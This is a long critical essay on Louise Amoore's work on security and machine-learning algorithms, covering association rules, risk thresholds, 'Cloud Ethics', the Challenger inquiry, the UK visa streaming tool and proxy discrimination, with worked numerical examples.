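# Louise Amoore's "Cloud Ethics" and the politics of machine-learning algorithms

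## From probability to possibility: security algorithms and Amoore's work up to 2013

Louise Amoore is a political geographer who has spent about two decades studying what happens when states and companies hand decisions about people to algorithms. She is a professor at Durham University in England, a fellow of the British Academy and, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Louise Amoore* page, the centre's director. She makes most of her argument in two books: *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Cloud Ethics* (2020), on machine learning. In 2020 the European Research Council began funding her project "Algorithmic Societies", which Durham University describes as a study of how machine learning changes the way societies recognise people, sort them into groups and act on inferences about the future. According to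 the European Research Council's *Louise Amoore* page, she has given evidence to a parliamentary committee on algorithms in public decision-making. She also sits on a UK government committee on biometrics and data ethics.

### Rules, weights and thresholds

An algorithm, in the sense relevant to Amoore's work, is a procedure that turns data about a case into an output such as a score or a yes or no. In a rules-based algorithm, people write the conditions in advance. For example, if a traveller paid in cash and holds a one-way ticket, the algorithm refers them to an officer. Anyone who can read the code can see which conditions produced the referral.

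Developers train a machine-learning model on past examples instead of writing its conditions themselves. They start with a general formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a set of examples, often labelled with the right answers. A training program runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the examples helped to produce right answers. The patterns the model uses are called features. In simpler models, developers choose the features, such as the price of the ticket or the country of departure. In deep learning, which stacks many layers of such formulas, the model finds its own features, and people often cannot name them.

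The output is commonly a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which it triggers an action. A border agency might, for example, refer everyone who scores above 0.8 for a search. If it lowered the threshold to 0.6, its officers would probably catch some offenders they used to miss, and they would certainly search more harmless people. Mathematics alone does not settle which threshold to use. In Woznicki's 2018 interview *The politics of artificial intelligence*, Amoore recalls that police operators and analysts often told her they could just move the threshold if the output was not useful.

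The border systems Amoore studied in the 2000s mostly applied written rules, though software could find some of those rules by counting.

### From the checkout to the border

Conventional risk assessment uses past events to estimate how likely future ones are. An insurer, for example, counts how many houses of a certain type burned down in past years and sets the premium accordingly. This method is of little use against an attack like those of 11 September 2001, which had hardly any precedents and which no government was willing to tolerate at any frequency. In *The Politics of Possibility*, Amoore argues that security agencies responded by trying to act on events that were merely possible, however improbable, instead of estimating their likelihood.

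*Algorithmic War*, a 2009 article by Amoore that supplied much of the book's first chapter, shows how the change came about. American investigators concluded in 2003 that government databases had already held enough information to expose the plot, had anyone connected it. If the failure lay in unconnected data, the remedy was software to connect it, which retailers already had. *Data Mining*, Seifert's (2005) overview for the US Congress, described techniques familiar from retailing and fraud detection as a key feature of many homeland security initiatives. Retailers also faced a similar problem, since they wanted to infer something about a customer they had never met. In the interview with Woznicki, Amoore describes how this "unknown consumer" became allied to the "unknown terrorist".

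Amoore traces the people and contracts that brought commercial methods into state security. Tom Ridge resigned as US Secretary of Homeland Security in 2005, founded a security consultancy and became a director of a company that made radio identification tags, which were soon proposed for passports and visas. US intelligence agencies adopted software that Las Vegas casinos had used to find hidden links among customers and employees. In 2007 the arms manufacturer Raytheon won a £650 million contract to lead e-Borders, a British programme to score people entering and leaving the country based on their travel data. The government later ended the contract because of delays, but the analytics subcontractors stayed on. In Amoore's account, technology also moved from the state to business. Radio tags, for example, have roots in military communications of the 1940s.

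Amoore worries about where the decision is made. By the time a border guard sees a flag on a screen, software designers and officials in an office have already judged which data to combine and how much suspicion a combination warrants. Amoore takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida the idea that someone who merely applies a rule has not decided anything, because a decision requires facing an uncertainty that no rule removes. On this view, the guard only carries out a response, and the real choices are made where no traveller can contest them. Hoijtink (2014) reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Krisis* under a title that joins its main themes, *Risk, Commerce, Authority*.

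### Association rules

The technique at the centre of this history finds which products sell together. Rakesh Agrawal, a computer scientist at IBM, published it with two colleagues in 1993. Kanellos (2004), in *IBM Research and Data Mining*, traces it to a lunch in the early 1990s at which an executive of the British retailer Marks & Spencer said the store was collecting all sorts of data and did not know what to do with it.

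An association rule has the form "baskets that contain X tend to contain Y", where X and Y are sets of items. Agrawal, in *Data Mining*, begins his own example with a customer who buys salmon and mussels. Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

- Support is the share of all baskets that contain both X and Y.
- Confidence is the share of the baskets containing X that also contain Y.

The analyst sets minimums for support and confidence, and the program finds every rule that meets both. There are too many possible combinations to count them all, but the program can skip many of them because a set of items is never more common than any part of it. If salmon and mussels together fall below the minimum support, no larger set that includes them needs checking. Analysts often add a third measure, lift, which is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain Y. A lift of 1 means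 that X carries no information about Y. None of the three measures shows whether X causes Y.

These methods reached homeland security before 2004, the year Amoore gives for their export. Agrawal had already spoken at a workshop on mathematics and homeland security. *Enlisting Math to Defend the Homeland* (Wildstrom, 2002) reported that it met in Washington on 26 and 27 April 2002, seven months after the attacks. The transcript of his session, which opens with Schatz's *Introduction by Session Chair*, shows that he had to alter little. He treated a web page as the basket and the names on it as the items, so the rules linked people whose names appeared on the same pages.

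Amoore has long used a quotation from this talk. In *Datawars*, Amoore and de Goede (2021) cite Agrawal as listing "financial support, Islamic leaders" among the characteristics to write into security rules. In the transcript, however, Agrawal was demonstrating a different technique, and the words come from a profile of a Pakistani website produced by a classifier trained on example pages. The quotation is therefore poor evidence about association rules, but decent evidence that religion was used as an ordinary category in these demonstrations. When someone in the audience asked whether the aim was an effective algorithm or a legal one, Agrawal answered that the example was illustrative.

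Rare targets are a problem for the method, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million people fly into a country in a month and 100 of them are smuggling drugs. An analyst tries the rule "if someone else paid for a one-way ticket less than five days before travel, then smuggler", which gives these counts:

| | Smugglers | Harmless travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the pattern | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
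| Do not fit | 80 | 997,920 | 998,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Support is 20 in a million, or 0.002 per cent. Confidence is 20 in 2,000, or 1 per cent. Smugglers make up 0.01 per cent of all travellers, so the lift is 100. A retailer would consider that superb, and at the same error rate would only waste some coupons. Officers who act on the rule, however, will stop 1,980 harmless people to find 20 smugglers, and will miss the other 80.

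The scientists at the workshop knew this. Jerry Friedman, a Stanford statistician, told the session that Schatz chaired that security agencies had to find rarer targets in more data than any company did, and that their adversaries would change their habits or plant decoys once they knew someone was watching. Agrawal said that most data mining does not find rare cases and "finds patterns which are dominantly present". The minimum support setting makes that almost unavoidable, because the program discards uncommon combinations, and those linked to terrorists will be the first to go. Agrawal thought the field was promising but not yet mature enough to use. Amoore's account of how the technique entered security would be stronger if it included these doubts, because they suggest that the demand came more from officials than from the method's record.

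Amoore (2011), in *Data derivatives*, reports that a flag for one-way tickets paid for by a third party within five days of travel produced clusters of false alarms on ski routes, because insurance companies were flying injured skiers home. The designers responded by adding a condition about flight routes. Amoore calls the standard behind such adjustments a "mobile norm", a picture of normal travel that shifts with the route, the hour and the latest batch of data. An e-Borders official told her that an anomaly would be self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment".

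She concludes that false alarms can never count as errors in such a system, since each one helps to refine the next rule. That overstates the case a little, because the designers did treat stopping the skiers as a mistake, and fixed it. But the fix helped only later passengers, not those whom officers had already stopped.

### The data derivative

Amoore calls the flag or score that such a system produces a data derivative. In finance, a derivative is a contract whose value depends on an underlying asset, such as a share or a bundle of mortgages. It lets traders separate one attribute of the asset, such as the risk that borrowers will default, and trade it without owning the asset. Amoore argues that a border risk score has the same structure. Software breaks a passenger's record into fragments (a payment method, a seat, a past no-show), recombines some of them with fragments from other sources,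 and produces a flag that agencies can share and act on with little regard to the person behind it. The score concerns who somebody might be. One designer told her that the team could know that a person "has been doing this and this and this" and stop them before learning their name.

The analogy captures the unbundling well, and also how the finished product hides the judgements that went into it. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked for the e-Borders pilot to cover flights between Pakistan and London, and British citizens of Pakistani origin became a category of interest. A flag that results from this political choice looks the same on the guard's screen as any other flag.

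The analogy with derivatives works less well for the "indifference" to underlying reality that Amoore stresses in both cases. A financial derivative eventually settles, and the price of the asset or the default of the borrower determines who pays whom. In her own example, the mortgage crisis, defaults on the underlying loans eventually caused losses for the people who held the contracts. A risk score has no comparable settlement. If officers turn a traveller away, the traveller cannot show that nothing would have happened, and a bad score harms the traveller rather than the agency that holds it. This difference arguably makes the security version worse, which would help Amoore's case, but she does not develop it.

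European negotiators got the number of passenger data fields sent to the United States cut from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner had meal choices removed because they could hint at a passenger's culture. Amoore thinks such privacy protections are misdirected, because agencies care about what they can infer from the data and can discard the data afterwards. Agrawal's workshop talk gives her some support. He proposed adding a random number to each person's age or salary before anyone collected it, and showed that a program could still reconstruct the overall distribution and build a usable model. Protecting each individual record therefore need not prevent inferences about people. But a rule cannot use a meal choice that the airline never sends, so limiting the fields does restrict what agencies can infer, unless other fields carry the same information. An official in Brussels also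 told Amoore that passenger data had a second use, as an indication of how normal people travel. That use requires keeping at least a summary of the data, which fits poorly with her claim that agencies can discard it.

### Whether a risk score is still a probability

That second use raises an obvious objection to the contrast between probability and possibility. Confidence, as defined above, is a conditional frequency, the proportion of past cases with X that also had Y. Anyone who uses it to judge the next passenger is estimating a probability from the past, which is what Amoore says security agencies have moved beyond. Amoore's own wording is also inconsistent. In *Algorithmic War* she writes repeatedly of "probabilistic" association rules, and the first chapter of the 2013 book is subtitled "Probabilities for a World of Possibility".

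Amoore argues that the new techniques change the relation between the elements but do not replace the old techniques. Officials still use the numbers, but for a different purpose. An insurer needs the estimate to be right, because wrong premiums lose money. A border agency, in her account, needs the estimate to justify an action, and it will act on a 1 per cent probability if the imagined harm is bad enough. If nothing then happens, nobody takes that as evidence against the rule. Later writers have mostly taken up this part of her idea. Fitzgerald (2025), for example, invokes her "logics of possibility" in *Death by Data* to explain a bias towards action in data-driven warfare.

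As a decision theorist would reply, acting on a small chance of a great harm is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, in which one multiplies the chance by the size of the harm. This defence requires someone to have estimated both, and to have checked afterwards whether about one in a hundred of the people flagged at 1 per cent were smugglers. Amoore's interviews with designers and officials, most of them from 2009, are good evidence of how these people understood their work, but they contain no hit rates that could show whether the e-Borders teams did this.

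The contrast between probability and possibility holds best for rules not derived from counts. Amoore describes officers and programmers composing rules in rapid question-and-answer sessions, asking what age range to set for drug couriers or whether to link seating patterns with a one-way ticket. One official said the aim was to automate a customs officer's intuition. The screen may show a percentage for such a rule even though no observed frequency supports it. For rules mined from data, "beyond probability" seems too strong, and the narrower complaint about thresholds and unchecked outcomes is enough.

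According to Amoore and de Goede, the written rules dominated only in the first decade after 2001. In the second decade, deep neural networks increasingly generated the rules, so officers and programmers had less to debate.

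## The argument of "Cloud Ethics", 2020

In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) asks what responsibility can mean when a neural network has learned a rule that nobody can write down. Anyone with access to a hand-written border rule can read it and argue about it, but a rule learned this way can't be examined like that. Amoore argues against the hope that experts can make an algorithm ethical by opening the "black box" (a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not its workings), removing its bias, or building a code of ethics into it. She described a growing frustration with the debate on "AI ethics", and its search for an accountable author in the source code, when she discussed the book with five geographers in an *AAG Review of Books* forum, also titled *Cloud Ethics* (Dwyer, O'Grady and colleagues, 2021).

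### Source code and bias

In 2017 New York City's council considered a bill to publish the source code behind the city's automated decisions. Erin McElroy, who reviewed the book for *Society and Space*, explains why Amoore finds this insufficient. The code of a machine-learning system mostly describes how to train and run the model, and does not contain the weights, which change whenever the developers retrain it. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, recounts a court case from the book in which an analysis of the source code revealed no racial prejudice, though Amoore thinks this settles very little. This is a good argument against publishing only the code, but not against a law that also makes an agency hand over its training data, its weights and its error rates for each group.

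Amoore's objection to removing bias began during fieldwork. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a recorded conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns, she recalls government computer scientists working on immigration who described bias as useful. They meant weighting some signals over others, which a model must do to produce any output. She concludes that an algorithm must always discriminate, and that nobody will ever be able to call one completely fair.

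The conclusion conflates two meanings of "bias". A model that looks for tumours has to weight some shapes on a scan above others. That does not mean it must miss more tumours in black patients than in white ones, and a hospital can measure whether it does. Till Straube, one of the geographers in the forum, noticed how often the book argues from double meanings, and even from the similar sound of "weight" and "wait", and asked how much of this was style and how much was method. Amoore replied that unsettling a word also unsettles the thinking around it, and asked what dangers lie in assuming that an algorithm could be unbiased. One danger is that a company that has equalised one error rate may sell its product as neutral, but that warning holds even if developers can reduce bias a good deal.

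### Cloud chambers, surgeons and a chatbot

The title refers to cloud computing and to the cloud chamber, which the physicist C. T. R. Wilson developed in the early twentieth century. A charged particle passing through the chamber's vapour leaves a trail of droplets, so physicists can photograph the path of something they cannot see. Amoore had used the comparison before, in an article whose abstract appears in Progressive Geographies' *Louise Amoore on ‘Cloud geographies’* (2016). She distinguishes "Cloud I", which concerns where the data centres are, from "Cloud II", which concerns what the computing makes perceptible. Like the physicist, an intelligence analyst who looks for threats in data works from indirect evidence. The analyst sees only a pattern that software has condensed, and other software would have condensed a different one.

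Amoore divides the book into three parts, "Condensation", "Attribution" and "Ethics". Condensation is the reduction of a mass of data to something a person can act on. One example is the da Vinci surgical robot, which she studied in a British cancer hospital. Its software retains data from many earlier operations. The surgeons kept saying "we", and when she asked whether they meant the team, they said they meant the robot too. Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, draws the lesson that neither surgeon nor machine can be accountable alone for what they do together. A court could still hold the hospital liable, because hospitals already answer for teams in which nobody can separate one member's contribution from another's.

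Attribution means both naming the author of an act and assigning attributes to a person. Amoore's discussion of authorship includes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, it was posting white supremacist messages. Newspapers treated this as a machine gone mad, but Amoore argues that Tay worked as designed, since its purpose was to learn from strangers and produce sentences nobody had written for it. Her argument seems right, but it makes Microsoft more responsible, because the company chose to let strangers train its product.

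The central case of the third part, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, is easier to understand after Amoore's main argument.

### Partial accounts

Amoore does not set the argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. A model's output about a person depends on training data, weights and thresholds that many people and programs have shaped, and no single author controls them all.
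2. So nobody can give a full account of why the model produced that output.
3. People cannot give a full account of themselves either.
4. We hold people responsible all the same, so responsibility cannot depend on a full account.
5. The ethics of algorithms should therefore begin from the partial accounts that are available, instead of waiting for transparency.

The third step comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that other people shape us before we are able to tell our own story, so part of it always escapes us. Amoore, in *Doubtful Algorithms*, quotes Butler's remark that such an account is "haunted by that for which I have no definitive story". (This is the manuscript of an article that appeared as *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019), on the same themes as the book's fifth chapter.)

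The argument works well against a company that claims it can't be blamed until someone explains its model, but it proves less than Amoore sometimes concludes. Even if no account can be complete, some are more complete than others, and one missing piece may be all that a wrongly accused person needs. There can also be a responsible party even without a single author. A police force that buys a model, sets a threshold and detains people based on the output can answer for those actions, regardless of how the model produced that output.

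Human and machine opacity also differ. An engineer can read every weight in a model, run it twice on the same input, then change the applicant's postcode and run it again, none of which is possible with a border guard. A model is hard to understand because it has so many interacting weights, whereas the obscurity Butler discusses comes from having a past with other people in it. A guard can also answer questions, apologise and fear punishment, which is part of why we hold people responsible despite their obscurity. A risk-scoring model does none of this, so the responsibility in the fourth step has to fall on the people and institutions around it. Guha also asks how a court could treat a convict as the single author of a crime if nobody is the single author of anything, a problem the argument as it stands leaves unresolved.

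### Ground truth and a score of 0.62

Engineers call the labelled examples they use to train and test a model "ground truth". Amoore argues that a model is only ever right or wrong relative to these labels. Suppose a police force uses a model to score arrested people on their risk of reoffending if released, and the label is whether police arrested them again. The model then learns to predict arrests, which are more common where there are more patrols.

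What counts as abnormal can depend on how many staff are available to respond to alarms. Amoore quotes a manual on anomaly detection by Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who advise readers to experiment with a model's sensitivity and to weigh finding everything unusual against getting more alarms than they can respond to. She saw similar experiments at a border agency, where a designer took his model to the operations team in the next building, compared its risk scores with the output they wanted, and adjusted the weights.

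If the custody model scores somebody at 0.62, the officer's screen recommends detention with a threshold of 0.60 and release with a threshold of 0.65. If 50 people a year score between the two thresholds, with an average of 0.62, and the scores are accurate, police would arrest about 31 of them again. The lower threshold detains all 50, including the 19 or so who would not be arrested again, while the higher one releases all 50, including the 31 who would.

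Other discarded alternatives are harder to see than the threshold. The same person might have scored 0.59 if the force had trained the model a month later, or if the label had been conviction instead of arrest. The force could also have offered supervised release, or decided not to score people at all. Amoore uses the novelist John Fowles's phrase "the trace of the rejected alternative" for what is left of such options, and she objects that the output preserves no trace of them.

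This is the first half of what she calls the double political foreclosure, in which many possibilities become one output. She overstates its technical side. In the manuscript she writes that the structure of a neural network dictates a single final value between 0 and 1, but many networks produce several values. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that she discusses in the book, scores each of 1,000 categories. Reducing the result to one number or flag is often a decision by the system's designers. They could instead show the custody officer the score, the threshold and how many people score just above or below it.

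In the second half of the foreclosure, attributes settle people's claims in advance. During the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a black man who had been in police custody, the county police used a service called Geofeedia to map social media posts. A neural network extracted the words "police terror" from pictures of placards on Instagram and used them as features. The software turned the protesters' claim about the police into data for predicting trouble. Amoore fears that a state which governs this way will be unable to recognise a demand that nobody has made before, since no past data contain it. "Foreclosure" is a strong word for what happened in Baltimore, where surveillance made protest riskier but the public still heard the claim.

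### Doubt and the unattributable

Amoore wants to restore the doubt that the output hides. Her model is the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals failed in the cold. The night before, the manufacturer's engineers had warned NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, but it was 28 degrees when the shuttle launched. NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked the people who worked on the components to write their own estimates on slips of paper, and got 1 in 25 from the seal engineers and 1 in 200 for the engines. At a public meeting, he put a piece of seal in iced water and showed that it lost its resilience.

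In Amoore's reading, Feynman wanted to show that nobody could calculate the risk and to let each group of engineers' doubts be heard, rather than to correct a number. The numbers seem more important than this reading allows. Two of the programme's 135 shuttle missions, flown from 1981 to 2011, ended in disaster. That rate, about 1 in 68, lies between the two engineering estimates and is far from NASA's. Feynman also found out who knew what and made them say it in public, which is close to what advocates of transparency want.

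Doubt does not always lead to caution, either. NASA's managers justified the launch by saying that the evidence about temperature was incomplete. Nathaniel O'Grady touched on this problem in the forum. He pointed out that people live with doubt in different ways and asked whether they would therefore respond differently to an algorithm.

The other part of her remedy is the unattributable, meaning whatever attributes cannot capture about a person. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, the British authorities used an algorithm that limited students to the range of grades their school had achieved in the past. Teenagers protested in the streets, and the government gave way. Amoore told Johns that they objected to the idea that anybody could calculate their potential from other people's results, and were not asking for a fairer algorithm. She calls it a moment when cloud ethics "broke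 the surface".

By her own account, though, this was an old-fashioned rules-based algorithm, and teachers and computer scientists could partly work out what it did. They found that it harmed schools in deprived areas most, while small classes, which are common in fee-paying schools, kept their teachers' more generous grades. The students may well have been defending their potential, but they also had evidence of unfairness because people could see how the rules worked.

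### Objections, and what to do with a flag

Emily Gilbert of the University of Toronto asked in the forum whether attention to opacity "shies away from" holding algorithms to account for their effects. She added that armies are not put off by learning that algorithms are partial and complex, and may invest in them for that reason. Amoore answered with the example of the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition. She thinks the protest was necessary but far from sufficient, because it separated war from commerce without challenging the underlying science. For example, Google and the US Department of Defense both funded Dex-Net, a system that recognises objects so that robots can grasp them.

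Pip Thornton of the University of Edinburgh wanted more about the large technology companies, which profit from sorting people and are unlikely to stop. Amoore agreed that she does not treat them as the main place to look for accountability. She said that when Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition, the first question was which other forms of recognition would spread as a result. That question is worth asking, but it does not justify demanding less of Amazon.

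She takes the same view of public registers. Helsinki and Amsterdam had begun to list the algorithms they use, and Amoore called such steps important but "insufficient". Few supporters of registers would claim that a list is enough, so the disagreement is about what to add, and the book offers little on that question. Amoore told Johns that she deliberately did not map out a political project. Jeffery counts the absence of policy recommendations among the book's greatest merits because it forces readers to think. McElroy finds the book distant from people who are already organising against such systems, such as the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. McElroy's view is more convincing, at least from the point of view of someone an algorithm has flagged.

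A regulator could take fairly definite guidance from the argument. An agency should have to record the thresholds and labels it considered and rejected, and say how many people fall just above the chosen threshold. It should answer for the outcome even if nobody can explain the score. The regulator should also be willing to conclude that the agency ought not to score people for this purpose at all.

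To appeal, the flagged person needs to find out that the flag exists, see the data behind it, and reach an official who can overturn it. Amoore is skeptical of relying on the official. An operator who stops someone in the street because of a facial recognition match does not see the weights and thresholds that produced it, and she doubts that any "human in the loop" could meaningfully engage with everything inside a model. But few appeals require understanding the whole model. The person who scored 0.62 may only have to show that one of the arrests on file was somebody else's.

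### Opacity and interpretability research

Amoore treats opacity as a permanent condition, and interpretability research, which examines models' internal activity to learn how they work, now offers a test of that. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards more immediate safety work, and that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both teams have full access to the weights and far more expertise than any border agency, so their experience supports her second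 premise.

Partial accounts, meanwhile, have been improving. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, which estimates how small changes inside a model affect its output and uses these estimates to identify the concepts the model represents at each layer. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar internal states, largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

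Lindsey thinks translation into text is tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The work has also become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

This weakens the part of Amoore's premise that matters most for policy. If researchers can measure whether one partial account is better than another, opacity comes in degrees, and a regulator has a reason to insist on the better account. Most of this research concerns large language models, and even perfect tools would explain only part of the custody case. They might show why the model arrived at 0.62, but a regulator would have to ask the police who set the threshold at 0.60 and why the force used arrests as its ground truth.

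## Machine learning as a political order: elections, visas and policing, 2020 to 2023

After *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore turned from how a single model affects a person to how politics changes when governments rely on such models. In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore (2022) argues that the shift from written rules to learned functions has paralleled the weakening of the welfare states and international institutions that Western governments built after 1945. The article appeared online in February 2022 and in print in 2023. Most of its examples are British and recent, including the 2016 referendum, visa applications, police cameras and exam grades.

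### Rules, functions and the postwar order

Cold War planners liked algorithms because any clerk or computer could follow the same steps and reach the same result. In Amoore's account, the welfare state similarly relied on explicit rules. If a rule grants a benefit to families below a certain income, a family that is refused the benefit can cite the rule. A deep learning model gives people no such condition to cite. It has a function that maps inputs to outputs, which training has fitted to examples and which changes when developers retrain it. Amoore thinks that governments working with such functions come to value adaptability over commitment, and even to benefit from social division, because it supplies new data. She is not nostalgic for the older order, whose rules could also be racist (she cites Agrawal's association rules), but she notes that ideas of human rights and democratic life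 developed alongside it.

She says that this relationship is not causal. Borrowing an image from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, she calls the state a "resonance chamber" that amplifies the power of deep learning. But two pages later she describes the shift to deep learning as "a condition of possibility" for Brexit and austerity. This much stronger claim implies that neither could have happened without deep learning, which does not fit the dates. Deep learning took off around 2012. Britain's austerity programme began in 2010, and British and American governments had been cutting welfare entitlements since the 1980s.

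Resonance is harder to test, because any two things that change in the same decades will look somewhat alike. Amoore's case would be stronger if agencies that adopted learned models went on to drop written entitlements faster than similar agencies that did not, and weaker if agencies loosened their rules just as readily with spreadsheets. She does not make this comparison, but she quotes officials who connect the two themes. The UN refugee agency writes of "competitive disruption" to obsolete institutions dating back to the Second World War. Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign and later advised the prime minister, told MPs that emergency planning "did not have the data architecture" for the pandemic and that companies had tools the health service could use off the shelf. Cummings is probably her best example, because he was both hostile to postwar institutions and enthusiastic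 about data, but he could have wanted better data in a pandemic without preferring learned functions to rules.

### Retroactive design

Amoore uses the term "retroactive design" for starting with a target output chosen by an agency, such as a cap on immigration or the number of intensive care beds. Developers then train a model towards that target with backpropagation, which adjusts the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until the result is close enough.

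Amoore argues that the political question has narrowed. People might have debated what a border is for, but now they discuss which adjustment gets closest to the target. Deleuze wrote that a problem always has the solution it deserves, meaning that how people state a problem limits the solutions they can find. Amoore reverses this, so that "the solution gets the problem it deserves". In an interview on The Good Robot podcast, *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, she recalls data scientists telling clients that they could "tune" a finished model to fit their needs.

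The argument confuses two kinds of target. In training, a target is the recorded answer for one example, such as whether officials refused a particular visa. An immigration cap is a goal for the total, and a model trained on past refusals is not trained to reach any total. The agency meets its cap afterwards by choosing a threshold score. With 10,000 applications and 2,000 places, it can set the threshold so that 2,000 people pass, whether the scores come from a model or from a points table that a clerk fills in by hand. The practice Amoore describes does happen, but it is government by quota, which is much older than machine learning.

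She also writes that under machine learning "there are no bad outputs", only targets and adjustable parameters. This is wrong as a description of training, which consists largely of measuring error. In the podcast she herself explains backpropagation in terms of the gap between the desired output and the actual one. Developers also test models on examples held back from training, and discard models that do badly.

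But as with the arrest records in *Cloud Ethics*, they measure error only as distance from the labels, so a model that copies officials' wrongful refusals scores better than a fairer one. Amoore's claim is better read as a warning about institutions that treat every failure as a way to improve the next version.

### What a neural network can approximate

Amoore supports her general thesis with the mathematical result that a neural network can approximate any function. She reasons that all political problems can therefore be posed as machine-learning problems.

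The result behind this is the universal approximation theorem. The mathematician George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any positive margin of error ε, there is a neural network g with a single hidden layer such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in that range.

The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. The network may need an enormous number of units, and training may never find it. Developers also have only a limited set of examples of f, and two networks that fit those examples equally well can disagree about the next case. Amoore partly acknowledges this when she quotes a textbook on the assumptions an algorithm needs to choose between solutions that match the data.

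The step to politics is weaker still, because the theorem applies only once there is a function to approximate, with a right output for every input. The question of whether a visitor overstayed has a right answer, but the question of whom the country should admit has none until somebody decides what counts as right, and that decision is the political problem. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and nobody seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about politics from his result.

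The inference is more plausible as a claim about what people believe. Amoore writes that the idea of universal approximation "becomes a powerful political idea", and an official who thinks a model can solve anything may well stop asking whether a problem is suited to a model. But she does not quote any official who reasons this way.

### The visa streaming tool

Amoore's main example of retroactive design is the "streaming tool" that the British Home Office used from 2015 to sort visa applications into red, amber and green. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), represented by the legal non-profit Foxglove, challenged it in court in 2020, and the Home Office withdrew it that August, before a hearing. Amoore treats the tool as machine learning, and her argument depends on this. She accepts that if it had used only written rules, removing a racist input would arguably have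 changed the results substantially. But she argues that a learned model can reproduce the same suspicion from travel, family relationships or time spent abroad.

The tool did not use machine learning. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), says inspectors saw the tool in use and describes it as "an Access database that allocates a score to various factors". These included nationality, age, occupation, travel history and the immigration offences of similar applicants over the previous year. In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Malhotra (2024) confirmed that neither the tool nor its successor used artificial intelligence.

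Amoore also writes that the challengers "successfully argued" that nationality was a proxy for race. No court ruled on the point, and the Home Office denied that the tool discriminated. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, since the Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. The case therefore did not rely on nationality being a proxy.

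Yet the tool fits parts of her theory fairly well. *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) explains that a refused visa counted as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality, and enough adverse events could put that nationality on a list whose members automatically got a red rating. Officials approved about 99.5 per cent of green applications and 48.59 per cent of red ones, so the list helped to produce the refusals that justified it. The blog likens this to reinforcement learning, but the loop ran through officials and a database and involved no machine learning.

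Officials also adjusted the tool to suit its results. An internal review in 2018 found that 65 per cent of the Indian applicants rated red had received visas, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". In other words, the reviewers wanted red ratings to match refusals more closely and proposed changing the criteria until they did, a manual form of retroactive design.

Events after the withdrawal support Amoore's prediction but not her explanation. Officials at first routed applications using four criteria, none of which was nationality. One was whether the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the last five years. In 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny, under a ministerial authorisation that permits discrimination by nationality. By the end of 2022 the Home Office had 41 profiles that sent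 applications for closer scrutiny, covering 21 nationalities, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. They combined nationality with other criteria, and the inspectors warned that those based on location might discriminate indirectly. Ministers and officials had decided to use nationality again, and the weights of a neural network played no part in its return.

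### Removing nationality from the inputs

Amoore's technical point about removed inputs is sound even though the visa tool does not illustrate it. Suppose, in an invented example, that 500 people apply from country A and 500 from country B. Officials have been refusing 50 per cent of applicants from A and 2 per cent from B, purely because of nationality. The Home Office now deletes nationality and trains a model on the past refusals, with recent travel to Europe as the only input:

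| | From A | From B | Refused in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent travel to Europe | 450 | 50 | 226 of 500 (45%) |
| Recent travel to Europe | 50 | 450 | 34 of 500 (7%) |

The officials refused half of A's applicants, whether or not they had travelled. But nationality is not one of the model's inputs, so it learns to give people who have not travelled a risk score of about 0.45 and everyone else about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags 90 per cent of the applicants from A and 10 per cent of those from B. A rule that flagged everyone from A and no one else would have given 100 per cent and zero, so deleting nationality has changed fairly little. Adding more features that correlate with nationality, such as the place of application, could close most of the remaining gap.

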